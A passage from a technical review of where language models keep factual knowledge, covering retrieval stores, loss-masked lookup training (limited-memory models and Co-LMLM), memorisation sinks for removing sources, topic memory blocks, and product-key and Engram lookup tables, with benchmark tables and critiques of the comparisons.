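The benefit of the store didn't shrink as models grew, at least between 150 million and 7 billion parameters. Larger models also kept improving with more retrieved chunks, up to 40 for the largest model compared with 10 for the smallest. On Natural Questions, however, using more than 20 passages didn't help, so better perplexity from a larger store or more results doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

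### What a single vector can miss

REALM, RAG and RETRO all reduce each passage to one vector before the question is asked. This makes search fast, but it limits which passages can rank highest together. For example, suppose six passages have vectors of two numbers each, spaced evenly around a circle. The two passages nearest to a query's direction are always next to each other, so only 6 of the 15 possible pairs can be the top two. If a question needs two passages on opposite sides of the circle, no query will rank both first, and moving those two together would separate other pairs.

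More dimensions help a great deal, in principle. With four numbers per vector, it is possible to make every pair reachable by placing passage number $t$ at $(t,t^2,t^3,t^4)$. For any pair $a$ and $b$, the expression

$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

is zero at $a$ and $b$ and negative for every other passage. Multiplied out, it is a dot product between the passage's vector and a query that depends only on $a$ and $b$, plus a constant that is the same for all passages. That query therefore ranks $a$ and $b$ first.

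This arrangement needs far more numerical precision than real indexes keep. With a million passages, the last coordinate reaches $10^{24}$, while the gap between the wanted passages and the next one can be as small as 1. The kNN-LM index, for instance, compresses each key of 1,024 numbers into 64 bytes. An encoder also has to learn from examples an arrangement that suits questions nobody has asked yet. So real encoders, which use hundreds of dimensions, can fail on combinations of passages that their vectors could in theory represent.

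Searching by shared words avoids some of this, because it in effect gives each word its own dimension. Lewis and colleagues compared their learned retriever with BM25, a standard word-matching method, and found that the better choice depended on the task. The learned retriever scored 44.0% on Natural Questions against BM25's 31.8%, but BM25 was slightly ahead on FEVER, a test of checking factual claims, at 75.1% against 74.5%. They suggest this is because FEVER's claims centre on named entities, which word matching handles well.

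### Why the facts stay in the weights

Lewis and colleagues ran a large swap test on RAG using 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave the model a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong copy, it named 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders, which shows that the store controlled most of these answers.

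The weights still seem to hold some facts. Among the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG got 11.8% right. It may have deduced some of those answers from clues in the passages, but the Hemingway example is harder to explain that way. Once the model had written the first word of a book title, it no longer depended on any particular passage to finish the title. BART, the language model that RAG uses as its generator, could complete the same titles without retrieval.

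Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO with retrieval turned off and found that it predicted text only slightly less well than an ordinary transformer. This is convenient for users, but a model that kept its facts in the store should do much worse without it. A test on factual questions might show a larger drop. By contrast, the limited memory model of Zhao and colleagues lost more than half its FactScore without its database.

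The training objective explains the difference. These models still learn to predict every token of their training text, including names and dates. Retrieval makes some of those tokens easier to predict, so memorising them lowers the loss less, but it still helps whenever the search fails. In RETRO, it also helps with the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, which have no retrieved text. kNN-LM's model finishes training before the store exists, so retrieval cannot reduce what it memorises. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard language model with RAG as one that keeps its factual knowledge in its parameters. The store adds new or updated facts, but deleting an entry does not remove any copy in the weights.

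### Compressing a store back into weights

Searching a large store for every token is slow, so some recent work trains a separate network to imitate the search results. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a kNN store from 207 billion tokens and recorded the next-token distribution from the nearest neighbours at each position. They then trained a second language model, the memory, both to match those distributions and to predict the actual next token. In use, the system doesn't need the store. The memory and an unchanged backbone process the same text, and the system mixes their predictions as kNN-LM does.

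In their main result, a backbone of 410 million parameters with a memory of 6.9 billion averaged 37.34 on 17 benchmarks. The backbone alone averaged 29.86, and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family, Pythia, averaged 37.24. They present this as a benefit of scaling memory separately from reasoning, but most of the 37.34 could come from the memory alone, which is in effect a complete language model with extra training. It began as a copy of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scores 36.30 by itself, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens, so the small backbone may add little.

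The experiments in specialist fields are more convincing. A memory of 1.7 billion parameters raised the average score across biology, law and finance tests by more than 9 points for every backbone from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It also beat an attached model of the same size that had trained on the same text in the ordinary way. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the memory scored 20.0 against 11.3 in biology and 41.9 against 38.0 in law. So imitating the neighbours adds a benefit beyond that of more training. On the largest backbone, though, the memory's lead over ordinary RAG was mostly in biology (22.0 against 7.7). It led by less in finance (47.3 against 42.8), and the two tied in law at 44.4.

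Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, argue that neighbours make a poor teacher, because their votes are too one-sided. In their kNN data, a single token had at least 95% of the vote at 87% of positions, whereas the language model itself was that confident at only 22%. A memory trained on such votes can override correct answers. Their alternative, ResMem, uses the backbone as its own teacher. The teacher reads retrieved passages before each stretch of text, and the student reads the text alone. A memory of 1.5 billion parameters learns a correction $s$ to the scores $z$ that the student's softmax turns into probabilities:

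$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(z+\gamma s)$$

The researchers set the scale $\gamma$ to 1 during training and tune it afterwards. Where the student's predictions already match its training target, the memory has nothing to learn, so it mainly stores the changes that the retrieved text and the actual next tokens would make to the predictions. The table gives average F1 over five sets of factual questions, with Mistral 7B as the backbone. LoRA trains a small number of added weights on the same text, and MLP Memory is an earlier module that imitates kNN votes.

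| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 32.8 |
| RAG with BM25 | 29.5 |
| Memory Decoder | 33.2 |
| LoRA | 33.6 |
| MLP Memory | 33.7 |
| ResMem | 34.5 |

ResMem's gain is real but small. Across 38,627 questions, it corrected 704 of the backbone's wrong answers and spoiled 381 right ones, while MLP Memory corrected 633 and spoiled 482. The RAG baseline is weak, since it did worse than no retrieval. Han and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of how it worded answers and when it stopped generating, and a learned retriever would probably have found better passages too. It is also unclear whether the new way of combining predictions caused the improvement. When Han and colleagues gave both kinds of memory the same teacher, the difference shrank to about 0.1 points, which could be chance. ResMem has a clearer advantage in preparation, since building its memory from a sample of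 Wikipedia required keeping 32 GiB of data, compared with 602 GiB for the kNN method.

Both designs lose most of what makes a store easy to edit. In a kNN-LM store, someone can delete an entry or change its token. In a trained memory, as in Titans, all entries share the same weights, so reliably removing one would require retraining the memory on data without it. Training text may also be easier to extract from a trained memory. Given the start of a training example, the biology memory of Wei and colleagues reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same text in the usual way. Users can still make bulk edits, such as detaching the law memory or replacing it with a newer one, without changing the backbone.

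## Can a language model be trained not to memorise facts?

RAG and RETRO learn facts in their weights because they are trained to predict every name and date in the text. The training objective for limited memory language models leaves those tokens out, and the models learn to look the facts up in an external store. In experiments with small models, this greatly improved factual accuracy and kept many, but not all, facts out of the weights. Other designs let the network memorise facts but try to confine them to parts that can be switched off.

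### Moving facts out of the training text

Zhao and colleagues began with about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and prepared the text in three stages:

1. GPT-4o annotated a small set of passages. Wherever a passage stated a fact about a named entity, it inserted a lookup call containing the entity, the relation and the value.
2. A language model with 8 billion parameters, lightly trained on such annotations, measured how predictable each call was from the text before it. The researchers discarded the least predictable 10%. GPT-4o could see the whole passage, so some of its calls depended on details that the text hadn't mentioned yet.
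3. Another 8-billion-parameter model learned to annotate from about 2,000 cleaned passages and then processed the whole corpus.

This annotator is small compared with GPT-4o but about 20 times the size of the largest model trained on its output. The calls it inserted also provided the facts for the store, since each one contains a complete triple.

Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." After annotation it reads:

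> Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

In the real data, special tokens take the place of the brackets, the comma and the arrow. The triple (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769) goes into the store, and the model trains on the expanded sentence with the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the returned value and the token that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. This is loss masking.

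| Part of the sentence | In the loss? | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
| Start of lookup, "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | Yes | When to look something up, and what to ask for |
| Returned value, "August 15, 1769" | No | Nothing |
| End of lookup | No | Nothing, since a program adds this token |
| "August 15, 1769" | Yes | To copy the returned value |

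The date still counts towards the loss once, but by then the model can copy it from the returned value. Gradient descent raises the score of the correct token (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the token already has. If an ordinary model gives "1769" a probability of 0.01, the increase is proportional to 0.99, and enough such updates store the year in the weights. The increase is proportional to only 0.01 if copying already gives the year a probability of 0.99. The returned value needs the mask because the model has nothing to copy the date from when it first appears there.

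The trained model writes the entity and the relation, and a program returns the value of the closest match in the store. The match doesn't have to be exact, so "Napoleon, Birthday" finds "Napoleon, Birth Date". This matters because the annotator produced 8.5 million different relation names. If nothing is similar enough, the program returns "unknown".

To check that masking works, Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors. The loss on those facts fell quickly under the ordinary objective but stayed high throughout training with masking, so the weights weren't storing the facts.

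### Accuracy and cost

On two tests, the largest limited memory model came close to Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters, and it beat Llama 2 on a third. PopQA, in the last column, consists of questions about people and things whose Wikipedia pages have few readers.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
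| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

Perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text also fell, from 7.7 for the ordinary model to 6.3. On T-REx, however, the researchers forced a lookup at the blank, and for the biographies in FactScore they raised the probability of the tokens that make up a lookup. The scores on these two tests are therefore better evidence of the store's value than of the model's ability to decide when to use it.

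Much of the benefit came from the facts that an ordinary model finds hardest to learn. Zhao and colleagues ranked the lookups by how much each one helped, then trained versions of a 176-million-parameter model with different shares of them. FactScore was 10.1 with no lookups, 26.1 with the most helpful half, and 30.6 with all of them. A typical helpful lookup supplied the name of the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor, while an unhelpful one supplied the prefecture that contains Kagoshima District, Kagoshima.

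The method needs a lot of computation for the size of the model. Annotating the corpus took more computation than training the ordinary model, and the inserted lookups made training itself take 1.7 times as much. Together the two steps took over three times as much computation as ordinary training, so an ordinary model trained with three times the computation would be a fairer comparison. The limited memory model also took 2.2 times as long to generate each token.

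Queries made of words can also go wrong and lead the model to answer from its weights. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter model looked up the manager under whom he became a regular player. The store returned "Japan national team", but the model wrote "Shinji Ono", a name that came from the weights, since the store hadn't supplied it.

### Asking with a vector

Co-LMLM, which Feldman and colleagues developed at Cornell University, replaces the written query with a vector. When the model needs a fact, it produces a special token, and the vector that its last layer computes there (the hidden state) serves as the query. A program finds the stored key nearest to that vector and inserts the matching value into the text. The values are readable snippets copied from documents, so they can hold facts that don't fit a triple, such as the aim of an operation to stop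 an oil spill.

Training has to make these vectors useful for search. Lightweight annotators mark the facts in each document and write a question for each, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The model reads both the document and the question. Let $f$ be its vector at the marked fact and $q$ its vector at the end of the matching question. A contrastive loss pulls the two together and pushes $f$ away from the other questions in the batch:

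$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{f\cdot q/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{f\cdot q_k/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, including the correct one. With $\tau=0.07$, raising a dot product by 0.1 multiplies its term by about four, so small differences in similarity have a large effect. A second, symmetric term matches each question to its fact. The full objective adds a quarter of this contrastive loss to the usual next-token loss, which again excludes the facts.

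The questions link different wordings of the same fact. Two documents may mention Napoleon's birth in different sentences, but the questions about it will be nearly identical, so training moves the model's vectors for both mentions towards the same point. After training, the researchers ran the model over the corpus and stored its vector at every marked fact as a key, but they did not store the questions.

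The Wikipedia store held about 240 million entries, while a rebuilt version of the earlier triple design extracted about 145 million from the same corpus. The table compares a Co-LMLM model of 360 million parameters with an ordinary model with the same architecture, training text and number of training steps. TriviaQA contains general quiz questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions designed to be hard. The last column gives the results of the removal test, in which the researchers prevented the model from starting a lookup.

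| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Perplexity on articles from Simple English Wikipedia fell from 14.0 to 10.5. The models hadn't trained on these articles, but the store probably covered most of their facts. Lookups were also made wherever the annotators had marked a fact, regardless of how likely the model was to start one there. Feldman and colleagues calculated a pessimistic version that includes this likelihood, and Co-LMLM still did better.

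The rebuilt triple design scored only 26.6 on PopQA and 5.6 on SimpleQA at the same size. Its PopQA score isn't comparable with the 50.8 above, because Zhao and colleagues had rewritten the questions as unfinished sentences. Part of Co-LMLM's advantage comes from using vectors as queries. A variant trained on the same annotated web text, but which wrote its queries as questions, scored 43.2 on PopQA and 7.5 on SimpleQA, against 50.6 and 21.7 for the vector version. It also took 13 times as long to form each query.

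### What remains in the weights

The removal test shows that nearly all of the SimpleQA score depends on the store. It is weaker evidence that loss masking kept those facts out of the weights, because an ordinary model of this size, trained on this much text, could answer almost none of the questions either.

T-REx is a more informative test because the ordinary model had learned many of the answers. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored 19 points below that model. A version trained on web text also fell behind on TriviaQA, scoring 9.2 without its store, compared with 18.6 for its ordinary counterpart. When Zhao and colleagues removed the store from four models, all four scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below their ordinary counterparts on T-REx. Lack of practice without the store may explain some of each gap. But together with the high loss on masked facts, these results are good evidence that the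 weights hold fewer facts than usual.

The weights still hold some facts. Annotators of the Co-LMLM text are instructed to leave common knowledge unmarked, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so the model is supposed to learn such facts in the ordinary way. The annotators also missed 19 of 723 facts in a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, and every missed fact stays in the loss. Some of the 13.5 on PopQA is probably guesswork, though, since even a model of the same size trained on four trillion tokens scored only 22.7.

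The FactScore result is puzzling because Co-LMLM scored higher without its store (18.7) than the ordinary model did (10.0). FactScore measures the share of statements that are true, so a biography with fewer specific claims can score higher than one full of invented detail. This is a likelier explanation than the weights holding more facts about people, which should also have improved the results on the short questions but didn't. Small ordinary models often make up details, and one from the earlier study described Ko Itakura as a pop singer's first album. A model that has learned to look up dates and names may write vaguer sentences when it can't. Counting the specific claims in each biography would test this. Without their database, two of the four earlier models scored above their ordinary counterparts on FactScore and two scored below, so their results don't settle the question.

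### Are the comparisons fair?

Feldman and colleagues also trained a 360-million-parameter model on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. It scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, which they describe as in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their model could look facts up in a store, while the other models answered from their weights. The comparison shows that looking up an obscure fact takes far fewer resources than memorising it, but not that the small model is as capable more broadly. The larger models could also use a search tool.

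An ordinary small model with retrieval is a better comparison. The table shows versions of the web-trained model. RAG means adding four passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia to the prompt.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

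Keyword search alone raised the ordinary model's SimpleQA score from 1.3 to 15.3, so most of the improvement on that test doesn't require changing how the model is trained. RAG also beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and, by a wide margin, on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern on T-REx and point out that its statements come from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia can find the exact sentence. Co-LMLM was clearly better than RAG on rare entities. Using both methods gave the best result on every measure, which suggests that they find different facts.

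However, RAG leaves the facts in an ordinary model's weights in place. The stronger argument for loss masking is that it gives control over which facts the model has. On TOFU, a benchmark for deletion, researchers could make both limited memory designs forget invented authors by deleting those authors' entries.

Deciding when to look something up is one bottleneck. When Feldman and colleagues forced the web-trained model to look something up before answering, its score rose from 36.9 to 43.3 on TriviaQA and from 21.7 to 27.6 on SimpleQA. The gain on PopQA was smaller because the forced lookups corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

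Finding the right entry is a bigger problem on PopQA. In a sample of 100 questions, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of those cases, it did a lookup at the right point but the store returned the wrong text. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, for instance, it retrieved the name of a cinematographer and then details of a photography magazine. In 12 cases, it never looked up the relevant fact. When asked who wrote the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. In the remaining case, it retrieved the answer but didn't use it. A few of the errors are debatable. For example, several books are called *Rage*, and the model named the author of a different one from the one in the answer key.

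There is also little evidence that moving facts out frees the network to become better at other things. If it did, scores on tests of language understanding and common sense should rise, but the web-trained Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 on five such tests and its ordinary counterpart 55.0. Among the models trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6 and the ordinary model 41.8, where guessing would score 30.7. The method therefore does little harm at this size. It is not known whether it would help or harm a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which would also have much more capacity to memorise whatever the annotators miss.

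### Confining memorised text to certain neurons

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, accept that a network will memorise text it sees repeatedly, and try to control where in the network this happens. They divide the neurons in each feed-forward layer into a shared group, which is always active, and a smaller pool of "sinks". Each training sequence has an identifying number that determines which sinks are active for it, so a repeated sequence always uses the same combination of sinks and other sequences use different ones. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

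Interference causes memorised text to collect in the sinks, though nothing directs the network to put it there. Suppose a story appears once every thousand steps. The shared neurons change at every step, so most of what they learned about that story is overwritten before it appears again. The story's sinks change less often and keep more of it. Once the sinks can predict the story, its loss is low, so gradient descent does little to store it in the shared neurons. Every story reinforces grammar and vocabulary, so the shared neurons retain them.

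Ghosal and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach, in which repeated text updates only one set of neurons and all other text updates the rest. The model became worse at predicting new text, and removing the memorising neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Memorisation sinks, by contrast, are off for most sequences during training, so the shared neurons have to learn to work without them.

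The researchers tested sinks on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with some children's stories repeated in the training text. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories far better than new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the model still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary one did. By this measure, up to half of the memorisation could still be in the shared neurons. The method also targets exact wording. When many documents state a fact in different words, they all reinforce it, as they do grammar, so it should end up in the shared neurons.

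### One switch for each article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, use the sinks to make particular sources removable. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of about six million articles its own set of sinks. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article uses 100 of those sinks. A random-number generator picks them based on the article's title, so related articles don't get similar sets.

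There are far more articles than neurons, so each sink neuron is used for about 75,000 articles. But each article uses a combination of 100 sinks, and two articles share only 1.25 of them on average. What the model learned from one article is therefore stored in a combination of neurons, and the model has difficulty recalling it when switched to another article's combination.

To test this, Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from the articles, had GPT-5 turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, and compared the probability the model assigned to the right answer with those it assigned to plausible wrong ones. They then replaced each article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. Recall of facts that appeared in only one article mostly collapsed, while recall of facts that several articles shared was largely unaffected. The results closely matched those of a model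 retrained without the target articles. Both models could still work out some of the facts that appeared in only one article.

A further test treated the Harry Potter books as a single source. With the sinks for that source turned off, the model relearned the books from extra training no faster than a model that had never been trained on them. An ordinary model that had been put through a standard unlearning method recovered the books within ten training steps. This is good evidence that the shared neurons stored little of the books' text.

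However, this method can only remove whole sources. To remove Marie Curie's birthplace, someone would have to switch off every article that mentions it, and would lose whatever else only those articles contained. Developers also have to define the sources before training. When the model is in use, something has to choose which article's sinks to turn on for each question, and in these experiments the researchers supplied the right article. Switching off an article's sinks also leaves its contents in the weights. Setting the relevant neurons to zero would remove those contents permanently, but the experiments tested only switching the sinks on and off.

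### Loading knowledge by topic

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) keep facts in blocks of trained weights that the model loads when it needs them. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into a tree of 16 topics, each split into 16 subtopics, and so on for four levels. Clusters have their own blocks of feed-forward weights, with larger blocks for broader topics. Given a question, the system finds the closest cluster at each level of the tree, loads the blocks along that path and adds them to the backbone. In one set-up, a backbone of 160 million parameters loads 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion.

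The control is a trained generic block of the same size as the loaded ones, which the model can use for any question. The table shows average accuracy with each type of block, on tests that need specific knowledge and on tests that rely more on common knowledge.

| Backbone | Specific, generic block | Specific, topic blocks | Common, generic block | Common, topic blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
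| 410 million | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Topic blocks added about four points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge, as expected if they hold mainly rarer facts. The effect was much larger on one narrow test. For the chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time, and adding topic blocks raised this to 83%.

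But the blocks seem to add facts without removing many from the backbone. With the generic block, the 410-million-parameter backbone scored 41.8 on specific knowledge, while an ordinary model with the same total training scored 41.1. If facts had moved out of the backbone, it should have done worse. This is unsurprising, since training uses the ordinary loss on every token and so still encourages the backbone to memorise whatever it can. (Some of the tests also measure common sense, which could hide a small drop.)

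The blocks offer only coarse control over what the model knows. When Pouransari and colleagues stopped the 410-million-parameter model from loading the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. Blocking that sixteenth would also affect every other topic stored in it, and no block corresponds to the atomic number of a single element.

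## Do learned lookup tables inside a model hold its facts?

The topic blocks of Pouransari and colleagues supply knowledge a whole subject at a time. A memory table supplies it in much smaller pieces, since the model reads only a few rows for each token. Some models with such tables depend heavily on them to recall facts, but these models also depend on the tables for mathematics and for handling common phrases. Because the model learns every row during training, it is hard to tell how much of this dependence comes from facts stored in the table.

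### Searching a million slots

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced the feed-forward part of one to three transformer layers with a table of keys and values. The layer turns its input into a query, finds the 32 keys with the largest dot products with that query, and returns a weighted average of their values. Gradient descent sets both the keys and the values, and each training token changes only the values retrieved for it.

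The search is the hard part. Comparing the query with a million keys for every token would be very slow, and a search index would go out of date as training moved the keys. Lample and colleagues avoid both problems by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million combinations, and each combination has its own value. If the layer also splits the query in two, the score of a full key is a simple sum:

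$$q\cdot(c,c') = q_1\cdot c + q_2\cdot c'$$

A lookup then takes three steps:

1. Compare $q_1$ with the 1,000 half-keys in the first list and $q_2$ with the 1,000 in the second, which makes 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors.
2. Keep the best 32 on each side.
3. Add up the scores of all 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs and keep the best 32.

Suppose the half-keys on one side score 5, 3 and 1, those on the other side score 4, 1 and 0, and the layer needs the best two slots. It keeps 5 and 3 from the first side and 4 and 1 from the second. The four sums are 9, 6, 7 and 4, so it picks the slots with 9 and 7. The half-key discarded from the first side could have reached 5 at most. Keeping only the best 32 half-keys on each side never misses a slot that belongs in the top 32, because any discarded half-key has 32 others on its side that would score higher with the same partner.

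On a large collection of news articles, a 12-layer model with one memory had a lower perplexity than a 24-layer model without one (15.6 versus 16.0) and ran almost twice as fast. In a smaller model, enlarging the table from about 16,000 slots to a million lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 18.0 and barely slowed it. The same model with a million ordinary keys processed 1,200 words a second instead of 35,700.

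A model can leave much of a large table unused. Without query normalisation, the model with a million slots read only 25.8% of them on the test text, and did no better than a model with a well-used table a quarter of the size. Normalising the queries raised usage to 80.3%.

### Do more slots mean more facts?

Perplexity can't show whether the slots help with facts in particular. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2025) tested this with factual questions in *Memory Layers at Scale*. In their best version, three layers share one table. They compared it with a mixture-of-experts model, in which layers have several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small trained router sends each token to one or a few of them. Like a memory table, the experts add parameters with little extra computation per token.

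The first four models in the table below share a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and were trained on a trillion tokens. Llama 2 was trained on twice as many tokens, with about ten times the computation. The Natural Questions column gives accuracy, and the other columns give F1.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 |
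| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 15.2 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 25.0 |

The memory helped most with questions that need a single fact and less with HotpotQA, whose questions need two, as one would expect if the slots mainly hold facts. However, the mixture-of-experts model is a weak baseline. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model on TriviaQA, and at this size it had only four experts, while current mixture-of-experts models have dozens or hundreds of smaller ones.

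The benefit also shrank in a larger model. Berges and colleagues' claim that memory layers improve factual accuracy by over 100% holds only for their smaller backbones. With a backbone of 8 billion parameters and a table of 64 billion, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 25.2 to 27.1 and F1 on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 68.2, gains of about 7% each. They didn't run a removal test, so the results show that a table lets a model store more facts, but not that the backbone then learns fewer.

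UltraMem, another design from 2025, also builds a large key-value table into the model and reads only a small part of it at a time. Its second version reached 120 billion parameters.

### Engram: looking up the last few tokens

In a product-key layer, the query comes from the hidden state, so the choice of slot can depend on everything the model has read. Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, chooses rows using only the last two or three tokens. It works in four steps:

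1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two keys. After "New York City", these are "York City" and "New York City".
3. Turn each key into eight row numbers and fetch those rows, then join all 16 into one vector $e$.
4. Decide from the context how much of $e$ to use.

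The third step needs a hash function, which is a fixed formula that turns a key into a row number. About a million billion combinations of three tokens are possible, too many for a table to give each one a row. A simple hash reads the tokens' numbers as one large number and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of rows. Suppose "York" is token 312 and "City" is token 047, which make 312,047. In a table with 101 rows the remainder is 58, and in a second table with 103 rows it is 60. If "Minster" is token 249, "York Minster" makes 312,249, which also leads to row 58 in the first table but to row 56 in the second. Engram's formula is more complicated, but it also uses several tables, because two phrases often share a row in one table but very rarely in all eight.

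The fourth step is a gate. Trained matrices turn $e$ into a key and a value, and the hidden state $h$ serves as the query:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=\alpha\,W_V e$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, so a match of 3 opens the gate to about 0.95 and a match of −3 closes it to about 0.05. The gate is useful because the same short phrase can mean different things, and because a row may contain traces of unrelated phrases. A small further step mixes in nearby positions, and the model then adds the result to its hidden state. Cheng and colleagues found that the gates opened on names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "by the way".

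This design limits which facts a lookup can return. Suppose each word is one token and the text is "Marie Curie was born in". At the last word, the keys are "born in" and "was born in", which appear in sentences about thousands of people, so neither can retrieve Warsaw. The row for "Marie Curie" could hold information about her birthplace, but the model reads it at "Curie", before "was born in" appears. Later layers then have to carry that information forward and pick out the birthplace. A triple's key includes the relation, whereas Engram relies on the backbone to handle it. A product-key layer is closer to a store of facts in this respect, since its query could in principle combine Curie with "born in".

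### Where the gains appeared

A table takes up parameters that could have gone to experts. To find the best split, Cheng and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and the number active for each token, then divided the spare ones between experts and a table. In models of both 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest with 20–25% of the spare parameters in the table. The improvement was small. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which lowered the perplexity from 5.61 to 5.53. But about 60% of the expert parameters could be moved to the table before the model did worse than one with experts alone.

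They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts in each layer for the router to choose from. The other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this saved for a lookup table. A third model kept the 55 experts and enlarged the table to 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Experts only | Engram, 27 billion | Engram, 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (little-known people and things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
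| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the scores in its table differ by 3.0.)

PopQA scores hardly changed, while scores on the reasoning puzzles improved by five points. If the table mainly stored facts, the largest gains should have been on PopQA and TriviaQA. The table may still hold some facts. Experts store facts too, and the Engram model had fewer experts, so an unchanged score could mean that the table holds about as many facts as the missing experts would have. But the result is evidence against the idea that a phrase table stores facts much more efficiently than experts do. Even the third model, whose table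 was more than three times as large, gained only 1.8 points on PopQA.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained models with two billion parameters and found that Engram raised the average score on five tests by about 0.8 points over experts alone. Their own design, which builds its keys from hidden states instead of tokens, raised it by 1.4 points.

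Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured how much of a backbone a table can replace. Kocur tested Chorus, a related module with tables for pairs and triples of tokens, in small models trained on Polish printed before 1918. With a table about as large as its backbone, a model of 16 million parameters matched an ordinary model 1.34 times its size. A model of 349 million parameters matched one only 1.16 times its size. Each added parameter was therefore equivalent to about 0.31 backbone parameters in the smaller model and 0.14 in the larger one. Tables can still be worthwhile because their parameters need far less computation. Models with tables as large as their backbones trained 3–11% faster than ordinary models with the same loss.

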